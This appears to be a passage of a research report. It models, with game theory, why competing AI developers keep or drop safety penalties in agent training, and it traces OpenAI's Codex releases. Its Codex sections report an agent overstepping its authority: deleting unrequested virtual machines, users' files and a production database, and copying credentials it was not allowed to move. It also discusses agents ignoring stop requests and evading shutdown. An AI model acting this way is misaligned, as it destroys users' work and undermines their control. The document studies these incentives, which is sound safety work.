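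They also argue that racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, partly because it undermines safety research. Faster development leaves less time to study AI at each level of capability. Much safety research also evaluates risks, and finding a danger is of little use to a developer that can't risk slowing down. Similarly, a test showing that an agent deletes users' files helps only if the developer can accept the loss of capability from a stronger impact penalty. They conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, and that international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

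This is a strong argument about what developers and states should do, but a weaker one about what they will do, because their choices depend on the prize they expect. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume only that firms believe being first is enormously valuable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise argue that states race all-out because they expect an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a state would lose less if a rival came first.

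Suppose the true value of e is 0.25 in the keep-or-drop game with mc = 1 and d = 0.2. Developers who knew this would keep their penalties whatever their rivals did, and each would get 0.88. Two developers who believed that e was 1 would both drop their penalties, and each would get 0.70. Believing in a large prize could also make it partly real. If investors and engineers choose the leading company because they expect it to win everything, the runner-up loses money and staff it would otherwise have kept.

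Better evidence about the prize could therefore change what developers do, but, like corrections to mistakes about the danger, it may have to reach all of them. If the true e is 0.5 and only one developer knows it, that developer still does better by dropping its penalties (0.60) than by keeping them (0.56). Fudenberg and Koh find a more extreme version of this problem when firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough never to stop, whatever the danger, both race until disaster, even if both are rational.

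## When customers pay for restraint

In the keep-or-drop game, customers care only about performance, so a developer that drops its penalties alone always gains a lead of c. Real customers also care whether an agent deletes their files. If they care enough, a developer loses more business by dropping a penalty than the extra performance brings in.

### The net cost of restraint

The following extension of the game is an original, unpublished calculation. Let v be the value that customers place on restraint, measured in points of performance. If v is 2, a customer is indifferent between a restrained agent and an unrestrained one that scores 2 points higher. A developer that drops its penalties alone gains c points of performance and loses v points of appeal, so its chance of winning is

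1/(1 + exp(−m(c − v)))

The net cost of restraint is c − v, which replaces c in both limits on d, the chance that a winner that trained without safety penalties causes a disaster. The table uses c = 5, m = 0.4 and full enmity.

| Value of restraint to customers (v) | Net cost (c − v) | Chance of winning after dropping alone | Lowest d at which both developers can keep their penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
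| 0 | 5 | 88% | 0.43 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Once v reaches c, a developer gains nothing by dropping the penalties. If there is any danger, each developer does best to keep them, whatever its rival does.

Customer demand matters most for penalties against ordinary damage. An agent that wipes one user's folder does not destroy the market for AI agents, so d is practically zero. Fear of a shared disaster then gives developers no reason to keep the penalty, and without demand even a tiny loss of capability would lead them to drop it.

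But the average value customers place on restraint can be misleading. Suppose c is 4, one customer in ten values restraint at 40 points, and the rest don't value it at all. The average v is 4, equal to c, but if only one developer drops its penalties, it still wins 83% of the indifferent customers and almost none of the others, which gives it 75% of the market. A few customers who value restraint highly can support a careful developer in a niche without changing what most people use.

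Customers also have to be able to tell the agents apart. A buyer who compares benchmark scores sees the performance gain immediately, but may learn about deleted files only from experience or from other users. Until then, the developer that dropped its penalties has the full lead of c.

### A market in which businesses bear the harm

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models businesses' demand for safety. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it to lower their production costs. The language model sometimes causes accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider bears none of these losses directly.

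The game has four stages. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own, and finally the firms decide how much to produce. A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevents them. The remaining cost, a, is what the firm would pay per unit with a perfectly trained model. The provider's data improves the model for every firm. A firm's own data helps only that firm, but is more effective because it fits the firm's work.

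The provider can charge more for a safer model even though it loses nothing from accidents. A safer model saves the customer firm money, which increases the total gain from the deal. The two sides bargain over how to split that gain, so the provider gets part of the increase through a higher fee.

The provider usually doesn't capture the full value of better training to its customers. Suppose better training would save each of ten firms $100,000, and the provider and the firms have equal bargaining power. If we ignore competition between the firms, each firm's fee rises by $50,000, so the provider would spend at most $500,000 on training that is worth $1 million to its customers. It can't insist on recovering its costs first, because it has already spent the money by the time bargaining begins. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry or for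 the market as a whole, including consumers.

Competition between the downstream firms generally has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. It counts those sales as a gain, although for the industry they are only a transfer. Firms therefore tend to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

Putting numbers into Tsoy's profit formula shows how strong this can be. Two firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) in a market of size 1,000, with costs of 0.5 per unit. Each earns 31.9. If one firm's safety work cuts its costs to 0.4 per unit, its profit rises by 24.8 and its rival's falls by 7.9. If the rival then does the same work, the rival gains 22.0. When the work costs 20, both firms therefore do it, and each earns 25.9 instead of the 31.9 it would earn if neither did.

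This is a prisoner's dilemma that pushes firms towards safety. The firms would be better off agreeing to be less careful, but their customers might not, since preventing accidents lowers costs and therefore prices. Whether competition weakens or strengthens restraint depends on who loses when an agent causes harm. It strengthens restraint here because accidents raise costs for the firm that chose how much to invest in preventing them.

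A fine for each accident also raises b, so firms have more reason to invest and will pay more for a safer model. If β is 0.5 and output stays the same, a fine that doubles the total cost of an accident leads a firm that does its own safety training to increase N by 59%, which reduces accidents by 21%. Accidents fall by much less than half because each additional piece of data prevents fewer of them than the last.

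A regulator can also set a minimum safety level and enforce it with audits. Tsoy finds that such minimums raise safety investment whether they apply to the provider or the firms. Strict ones also reduce profits, so firms may adopt AI more slowly and the provider may leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy doesn't find this effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

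Three of Tsoy's assumptions limit how far the results apply to restraint penalties. The main model has only one provider, so there is no race between developers. If there were two, a firm would pay extra only for safety that the other provider didn't offer, which *v* accounts for in the net cost. More safety training also never makes the model less useful, because *a* already reflects the balance between safety and usefulness that minimises the firm's costs. The market therefore provides the amount of restraint buyers want, which can be less than other people need. Finally, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce.

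### Training Codex to leave users' work alone

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a rare chance to follow one impact penalty across several releases. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) already describes the reward for leaving a simulated user's edits alone that OpenAI later used for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the models were working. It also built a test of whether an agent preserves such edits. Two earlier models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex, scored 0.66 and 0.70 out of 1, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75.

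GPT-5.2-Codex had the same kind of training and scored 0.76, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI combined the reward with extra instructions in Codex's command-line tool so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing, and the score rose to 0.88.

A harder test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave a very different result. Agents had to undo their own changes after a long session without touching the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.08 for preserving the user's work. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI trained on this kind of task, scored 0.53. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a small further improvement.

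| Model | Date of system card | Preserving the user's edits | Preserving the user's work when undoing a long session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | – |

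GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next model family, lost part of the gain on the original test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a revised score of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for Sol and 0.73 for Luna, the cheapest model in the family. If the score is the share of runs in which the agent did not overwrite the user's data, overwrites rose from 12% of runs with GPT-5.5 to 17% with Sol. OpenAI designed these runs to provoke overwriting, so rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

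Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44 on a combined measure that requires the agent to finish the task and leave the data unharmed. A customer who judged them only by this measure would have seen no difference.

OpenAI says it trained the GPT-5.6 models to keep a strong standard of avoiding overwrites, so the lower score does not show that it dropped a penalty. It removed the additional cautionary prompting it had used when testing and deploying earlier models, and describes this as part of improving the agent's autonomy. Sol scored 0.83 without that prompting, higher than GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.76, so training alone may well have been protecting users' edits better than before. A developer can therefore reduce an agent's overall restraint while keeping or strengthening its training penalties.

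### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

OpenAI had other evidence that Sol was more likely to overreach. Before release, it took recordings of internal coding sessions and had both Sol and GPT-5.5 continue them from the same points, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor then graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI found that Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw a similar increase when its own staff used the model. The absolute rates remained low.

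In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings. Customers also pay for persistence, since an agent that gives up less easily finishes more tasks. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, 2026, advised users to supervise it during long coding sessions, and said that reducing the behaviour was a major focus of research for future models.

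Complaints followed within days. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote that Sol had deleted almost all the files on a Mac (Сизов, 2026, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*). The developer Bruno Lemos lost an entire production database, the live data behind a working product, and wrote that no other model had done this. A third developer lost some files but had backups. One developer said the damage began after the agent had finished its task (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*).

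A few posts cannot show how often Sol deleted files, or whether it did so more often than earlier models. In the OpenAI user forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a GPT-5.4 user had already reported losing 700 GB after asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from one project.

On July 16, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of Codex deleting users' files. According to the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and ran it without a sandbox or automatic review. Codex's standard sandbox lets the agent edit files only in the current project. The agent tried to change HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real personal folder by mistake.

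OpenAI's response seems to have focused on the product around the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August updates, Codex was still using the July version of Sol on August 6, so OpenAI had not replaced the model in Codex during the first four weeks. Two weeks later, Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw that let Codex delete real files when cleaning up temporary folders. Such a patch prevents the accident that customers complained about, but it does not necessarily make the model more careful in other situations.

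The case supports the idea that customers can put pressure on a developer, because OpenAI investigated and explained the deletions within a week of release. It is weaker evidence that customers will pay for restraint in advance. Some of these users had switched off the sandbox themselves. OpenAI also recalls that it first launched Codex in the cloud without internet access, then let users turn access on because they said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. So v is negative for some customers and certain restraints, at least until something goes wrong.

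### Which harms buyers will pay to prevent

Customers noticed the deleted files because the damage was immediate and the files were their own. In another of OpenAI's internal examples, the harm would be much easier to miss. A job on a remote computer could not read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to that computer and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials. Anyone who checked only whether the job was running would have seen nothing wrong. If a thief later used the copied credentials to steal data, the user might never connect the theft with the agent, and the victims might not be the developer's customers.

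A simple estimate of v is the full value of preventing a harm, times the share of the harm that falls on the buyer, times the chance that the buyer notices the harm and blames the agent. The numbers below are invented to show how much these factors matter. Each penalty lowers capability by 3 points.

| Harm | Full value of preventing it, in points | Share that falls on the buyer | Chance that the buyer notices and blames the agent | v | Net cost |
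|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the user's files | 4 | 100% | 90% | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Copying credentials | 4 | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Evading shutdown in a very capable system | 40 | 1% | 10% | 0.04 | 2.96 |

The third harm is ten times as serious as the first, yet buyers pay almost nothing to prevent it. Under competition, developers would keep the first penalty but face almost the full pressure of the race to drop the other two.

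Developers are most likely to keep budget penalties, because overspending shows up on the bill. A developer that charges a flat subscription pays for wasted steps itself, so it has a direct reason to prevent them. One that charges per token earns more from a wasteful agent until customers compare the cost of a finished task, so it will keep a budget penalty only if it has to compete on price.

Customer demand supports an impact penalty more strongly for deleted files and crashed databases than for damage that is slow, hidden or borne by someone else. A developer that trains mainly against the harms customers report could therefore produce an agent that never deletes a user's folder but still copies credentials. Contracts and fines can help by making the buyer bear more of the harm to others, which raises v. Models of repeated races add another deterrent, the chance that unsafe developers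 are exposed, but this also depends on someone discovering what the agent did.

Customers have some reason to pay for an agent that stops when they tell it to. In the incident with the virtual machines, Sol stopped after the user objected. But failures are too rare for most customers to compare products by experience. Biyani and colleagues measured two average rates at which agents ignored stop requests, and the lower was 0.8%. At that rate, a customer who interrupts an agent ten times a year would see a failure about once every 12 years.

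With a very capable system, fear of disaster could still lead developers to keep the interruption penalty. If evading shutdown were likely to destroy the developer's own prize, d would be high. At a net loss of about 3 points, both developers could keep the penalty in equilibrium as long as d was at least about 0.35. Neither customer demand nor fear of disaster supports penalties for harms such as the copied credentials, because buyers seldom notice these harms and they are too small to threaten the developer's business.

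## What changes when developers can see one another

Customers may never learn that an agent copied their credentials, but developers have the skill and motive to study their rivals. A developer might find out how capable a rival's next agent is, how strong the rival's training penalties are, or that the rival has slowed down. Each discovery affects the developer's choices differently, and knowing more does not always make restraint easier.

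### Learning how strong a rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is often more dangerous than private knowledge, but their model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for two competitors whose chances of winning follow the logistic formula, where m is the decisiveness of the race.

Disclosure can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to cut safety. If two competitors discover that they are far apart, the leader can be careful without much risk of losing its lead, and the other has little hope of catching up. If they discover that they are almost level, both have a strong reason to cut safety.

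Noise weakens the second effect. If two equal competitors with full enmity have chosen the same safety level s, a small cut ε raises a competitor's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning is worth s, so the competitor gains smε/4. It also loses ε/2, because the cut adds danger in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/m. At m = 5, both competitors keep 40% of full safety, whereas without noise they would keep none.

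The table extends this calculation to unequal competitors. A gap of 1 means the leader's capability advantage equals the performance lost to full safety.

| Known gap in capability | Risk of disaster at m = 5 | Risk if the smallest lead always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 0% |

A little noise matters much less when capabilities are private, because the winner and loser usually differ enough in capability that noise seldom changes the result. Competitors therefore raise their safety more slowly as the contest becomes noisier. As m falls, public information goes from being more dangerous than private information to being safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, this switch happens at m = 6.

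That contest is extremely decisive. It corresponds to an mc of 6 in the keep-or-drop game, where a developer that alone dropped its training penalties would beat an equal rival 99.8% of the time. The market for AI agents is almost certainly noisier than that, so published benchmark results are more likely to reduce risk there than to increase it, although the switching point depends on µ and e.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close competitor and started a race in space. The paper gives one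 historical case for each combination of a small or large gap with public or secret capabilities, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it.

Even when developers disclose their capabilities, risk is higher if the loser's agent can also do harm. At m = 5 and full enmity, two equal competitors keep 40% of full safety if only the winner's safety matters, but 20% if both developers' safety matters equally, so the risk rises from 60% to 80%. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations with public capabilities, risk also rises steadily as the loser's share of responsibility for safety grows.

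Private information adds another problem when enmity is below 1. Weak competitors become more careful, because their safety now matters to them even if they lose. Moderately strong competitors then take the most risk, and they win more often than weak ones.

Developers may soon know less about one another's best models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, while 20% expected labs to release them.

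*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that disclosure would show outsiders how fast developers are progressing internally. It also warns that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could lead competitors to speed up. This warning matters more for automated research than for the market for coding agents, because a small lead in automated research could grow quickly and make the race more decisive.

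Publishing a score also differs from publishing the method behind it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none can get ahead.

### Learning how a rival trains

Anyone can test an agent once it is on sale, but the tests do not reveal the penalty weights the developer used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on and what safety problems arose during development, but outsiders often do not.

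Developers have commercial reasons for this secrecy. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that full disclosure of training data could reveal safety training that competitors could copy. Copying restraint penalties might reduce risk, because a cheaper way to prevent deletions would give a rival less reason to tolerate them. But the developer that paid for the research would lose any customers it had attracted by being more careful.

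Even a public incident may reveal little about training. In 2026, OpenAI staff described at a security conference how its agents had broken into the company's own systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, repeated the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's inference that OpenAI had kept training the same model afterwards. Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, stressed that this was not inside knowledge and urged OpenAI to explain what it had done.

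No published model appears to address what happens when rivals can see each other's training. A first answer comes from the keep-or-drop game, assuming one developer chooses first and cannot change its choice later. At mc = 1 and d = 0.4, a rival that sees the first developer keep its penalties gets 0.50 by keeping its own and 0.44 by dropping them, so it keeps them. Expecting this, the first developer keeps its penalties too. Visible training therefore leads both developers to the better of the stag hunt's two equilibria.

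Developers who can see one another's choices still face a prisoner's dilemma. At d = 0.2, a rival that sees the first developer keep its penalties gets 0.58 by dropping its own, which leaves the first developer with 0.27. Both therefore drop their penalties. The prospect of a later response could still deter them, but that depends on how soon rivals notice a change.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

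At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These remarks fit a stag hunt, although a promise to pause if everyone else does is easy to make.

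Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks and ask what makes such coordination hard. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each one stops, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. Better technology raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing, and it ends all profits permanently. Once both have stopped, they can safely sell what they have built.

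As the technology advances, it eventually becomes so dangerous that a firm would want to stop even if its rival had stopped and continuing would win it customers. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and then have no reason to continue alone.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, further development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30% per unit of time. When the firms are level, a firm that continues alone gains another 50% by taking customers from its rival. The rate of disaster starts at 20% and grows exponentially at 40%, so the firms reach the limit when

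0.2 · exp(0.4t) = 0.8

which gives t ≈ 3.5. There is also a lower limit, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting line. Here it is about 1.9, and every equilibrium ends between the two. If customers always divided evenly between the firms, both limits would be about 1.0, so the contest for customers makes the firms go further even when they can see each other perfectly.

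### When the news arrives late

A firm that stops is worse off if its rival takes time to notice, because the rival keeps improving and taking the first firm's customers while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there can be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Stopping together may still be an equilibrium too, so a long delay doesn't make disaster inevitable.

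Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for a case in which the danger is already high enough that both firms would prefer to stop together. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's development lowers it, h the rate of disaster and r the discount rate. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

(h − a + b)/(ra)

With a = 0.5, b = 0.25, h = 1 and r = 0.1, and with time in years, the limit is 15 years, even though disaster arrives after a year on average if the firms keep racing. The limit is this long because safe profits would be worth ten times the firm's current annual profit, while racing forever is worth only 1.2 times that annual profit. Even a 6% chance that the rival notices before disaster is therefore enough to justify stopping. The limit is shorter for less patient firms, falling to three years at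 a discount rate of 50% a year.

When firms learn of each other's decisions sooner, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, because the firm that continues during the delay gains a small lead. Each may therefore wait for the other. A shorter delay reduces this lead, and the firms go less far beyond the limit that would apply if they saw each other's decisions immediately.

### Trust, and why faster news can hurt

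All this assumes that both firms are known to be rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that never stops, whatever it sees. A company whose leaders thought the danger was imaginary would behave this way. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that its rival will follow when it finds out. Faster news makes this more attractive, because the firm spends less time stopped while its rival continues. Or both can stop on an agreed date. Faster news can undermine such an agreement, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops.

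The outcome depends on the level of trust. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. When it is intermediate, they may stop together immediately or race forever. When it is high, stopping first is worthwhile for a firm unless its rival is already likely to stop first. This limits the probability that two rational firms race forever.

The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the example above, with r = 0.1. Each cell shows what happens if both firms are rational but neither is sure that the other is.

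| Average delay | Each thinks the other is 8.3% likely to be rational | Each thinks the other is 50% likely to be rational |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | They may stop together or race until disaster | At most a 10% chance of racing until disaster |
| 1 year | They race until disaster | At most a 1.5% chance of racing until disaster |
| 6 months | At most a 90% chance of racing until disaster | At most a 0.7% chance of racing until disaster |

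In the first column, shortening the delay from three years to one eliminates the only good equilibrium. Shortening it further helps, but the guarantee remains weak. In the second column, faster news only improves the guarantee. The thresholds are low because disaster is so likely in this example that even a small chance of a cooperative rival is worth taking. But if that chance is below about 4.7%, even instant news does not stop the race.

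Clark concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, along with tools to verify it, and compares this to nuclear arms control. The comparison fits well when developers trust one another highly. At intermediate levels of trust, modestly better monitoring could destroy an agreement to stop together, so developers would need to build trust at the same time or make the monitoring very fast.

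### Hidden progress and the pace of development

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at any time, from a full pause to full speed, instead of only letting them stop for good. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm's technology is ahead of what safety research can handle, so firms that advance at speed g face no danger. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

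Let a and b again be the effects of a firm's own development and its rival's development on the firm's profit. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(a − b). If its rival is already racing, a firm that races instead of pacing raises its own profit growth by (1 − g)a. These two numbers divide the possible levels of danger into three regions, where danger is measured as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever worth the same as it is under the actual, rising danger.

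- Below the lower number, danger is too small to deter racing, and no equilibrium of the main model keeps both firms pacing.
- Between the two numbers, both racing and pacing are equilibria, because each firm wants to do what the other does.
- Above the higher number, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is.

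In that main model, equilibrium choices depend only on the current state of the race. Faster safety research lowers both dividing lines and so favours pacing. It leaves firms with less to gain by going beyond what is safe, whereas in the risk compensation described earlier, safety research made extra performance less dangerous.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a fixed delay L. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races. In the middle region, pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if L is short enough.

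A calculation made for this report with their formula shows how short. Suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year. Safety research moves at half that speed, the discount rate is 30% a year, and the rate of disaster is constant once technology is ahead of safety research.

| Rate of disaster when technology is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which both firms can keep pacing |
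|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% a year | 2.7 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any delay |

Hidden progress matters most when the danger is barely large enough for the firms to prefer pacing. If they slightly underestimate the danger, a disclosure delay that would have allowed pacing becomes too long. In this version of the model, racing is also an equilibrium whatever the delay, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but cannot guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator based at the company.

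### When rivals notice a dropped penalty late

Hidden capability is the closest published analogue to a hidden change in training. A developer that drops a penalty gains performance immediately. Rivals respond only when they notice, so the developer gains more the longer they take.

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose dropping an impact penalty earns a developer an extra $1 million a month. When its rivals notice, they drop theirs too, and the advantage disappears. Every agent now deletes files more often, so customers buy less from all the developers, which costs the first one $6 million in total.

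| Months before rivals notice | Gain until then | Later loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $3 million | $6 million | −$3 million |
| 6 | $6 million | $6 million | 0 |
| 12 | $12 million | $6 million | +$6 million |

The developer keeps the penalty if it expects rivals to notice within six months. This break-even time is shorter if some of the customers it attracts stay, as the hidden lead does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If each month of advantage also brings $500,000 of later business, dropping the penalty pays when rivals take more than four months to notice. Discounting also shortens the break-even time, because the loss comes later than the gain.

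Slow detection especially favours partial cuts, because detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many tests. Suppose rivals test at a steady rate and would notice the penalty's complete removal after four months. The developer would gain $4 million in that time and then lose $6 million, so it would not remove the penalty. But if halving the penalty brings half the monthly gain and takes 16 months to notice, the developer would gain $8 million before losing the same $6 million, so it would halve the penalty.

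The smaller cut becomes even more profitable if rivals respond in proportion, for example with a response that costs the developer only $3 million. A mild response avoids a general collapse of restraint, but it deters small violations less.

How long rivals take to notice a dropped penalty also depends on which penalty it is. Users complained about deleted files within days of GPT-5.6 Sol's release, and rivals could read those complaints too. Copied credentials might go unnoticed for years. A rival may notice a weaker interruption penalty only if it looks for one. It would need to interrupt each of the two models about 2,900 times to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in ignored stop requests from 0.8% to 1.6%. An AI company could afford that for an ordinary coding agent, but it would have to know which situations to test.

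### Where the comparison with speed breaks down

These models concern how fast firms develop technology, and some of their results depend on assumptions that don't hold for training penalties. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, whereas a developer can restore a penalty in one model and weaken it again in the next. Fudenberg and Koh note that their upper limit on racing no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat of a renewed race could then lead firms to stop earlier or keep them racing beyond the limit.

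In that race model, stopping also removes the danger. But a developer that restores its safety penalties still has customers using older agents trained without them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the danger of having an AI system in use from the danger of training a stronger one, and a pause ends only the danger from training.

Fudenberg and Koh show how much this matters. If danger persists after both firms stop, a firm at the limit compares its growth in profit with

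(growth of the danger per unit of time)/(discount rate + current danger)

A severe but constant danger does not stop the race, because stopping would not reduce the danger. Similarly, if weakened agents stay in use for years, developers may see little benefit in training the next one more carefully unless they also withdraw the old ones.

In both papers, only the more advanced firm's technology creates danger, but an agent with weak penalties can do harm whichever company built it. A leading developer that restored its penalties would remove only part of the danger, so it has less reason to restore them before its rivals do.

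A release also ends the secrecy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because rivals then learn how capable the model is. But they may still not learn how the developer trained it. Discovering a dropped penalty could therefore take them much longer than the time between training and release, and the table of acceptable delays would overestimate how often restraint survives.

Finally, both models assume that what developers learn about one another is always correct. In practice, a rival that studies an agent's behaviour can easily mistake the cause of a change. For example, a rival that did not know about the change in prompting could have taken GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score for preserving users' edits as a sign of a weakened penalty.

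Chance can produce the same pattern. If two models each preserve edits 88% of the time and a rival tests each in 100 runs, the newer one will score at least five percentage points lower about one time in six. A rival that took the lower score as proof that the developer had dropped a penalty might drop its own, even though the developer had not. More runs would make such mistakes rarer, but a developer that really had dropped a penalty would continue to benefit during the extra testing.

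## Repeated races and what players do in them

Developers reset their penalty weights for every new model, so a race between them has many rounds. In each round, a developer can copy what its rival did last time, punish a rival that dropped its penalties by dropping its own, or try to catch up after falling behind. The threat of retaliation can lead developers to keep penalties they would drop in a single-round race. But if progress accumulates from round to round, a developer that drops its penalties early can also gain a lead that decides the race.

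### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers that need W rounds of work to reach a goal, such as dominance in some field of AI. In each round, a developer plays either safe, which costs k and moves it forward at speed 1, or unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, f. The developers share an income b every round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever reaches the goal first wins a prize B. Training with full-strength safety penalties corresponds to safe play, and dropping the penalties corresponds to unsafe play.

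A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2. In each unsafe round, there is also a probability q that others find out and the developer loses that round's income.

In the main example k is 1, b is 4 and f is 1.5. Leaving aside the prize and both risks, a developer earns this much per round:

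| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A developer earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, and two unsafe developers even earn more than two safe ones. The risks are the only reason for either developer to play safe.

Han and colleagues compared three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer plays safe in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

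### How a practice spreads

The model assumes that developers copy successful strategies rather than work out their best one. This approach, evolutionary game theory, came from biology, but here "evolution" only means that developers copy higher-earning strategies more often.

Picture 100 developers that race against one another in pairs. From time to time, one of them compares its average earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

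1/(1 + exp(−β · difference in earnings))

At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying one that earns 10 more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Developers occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculated how much of the time each strategy prevails in the long run.

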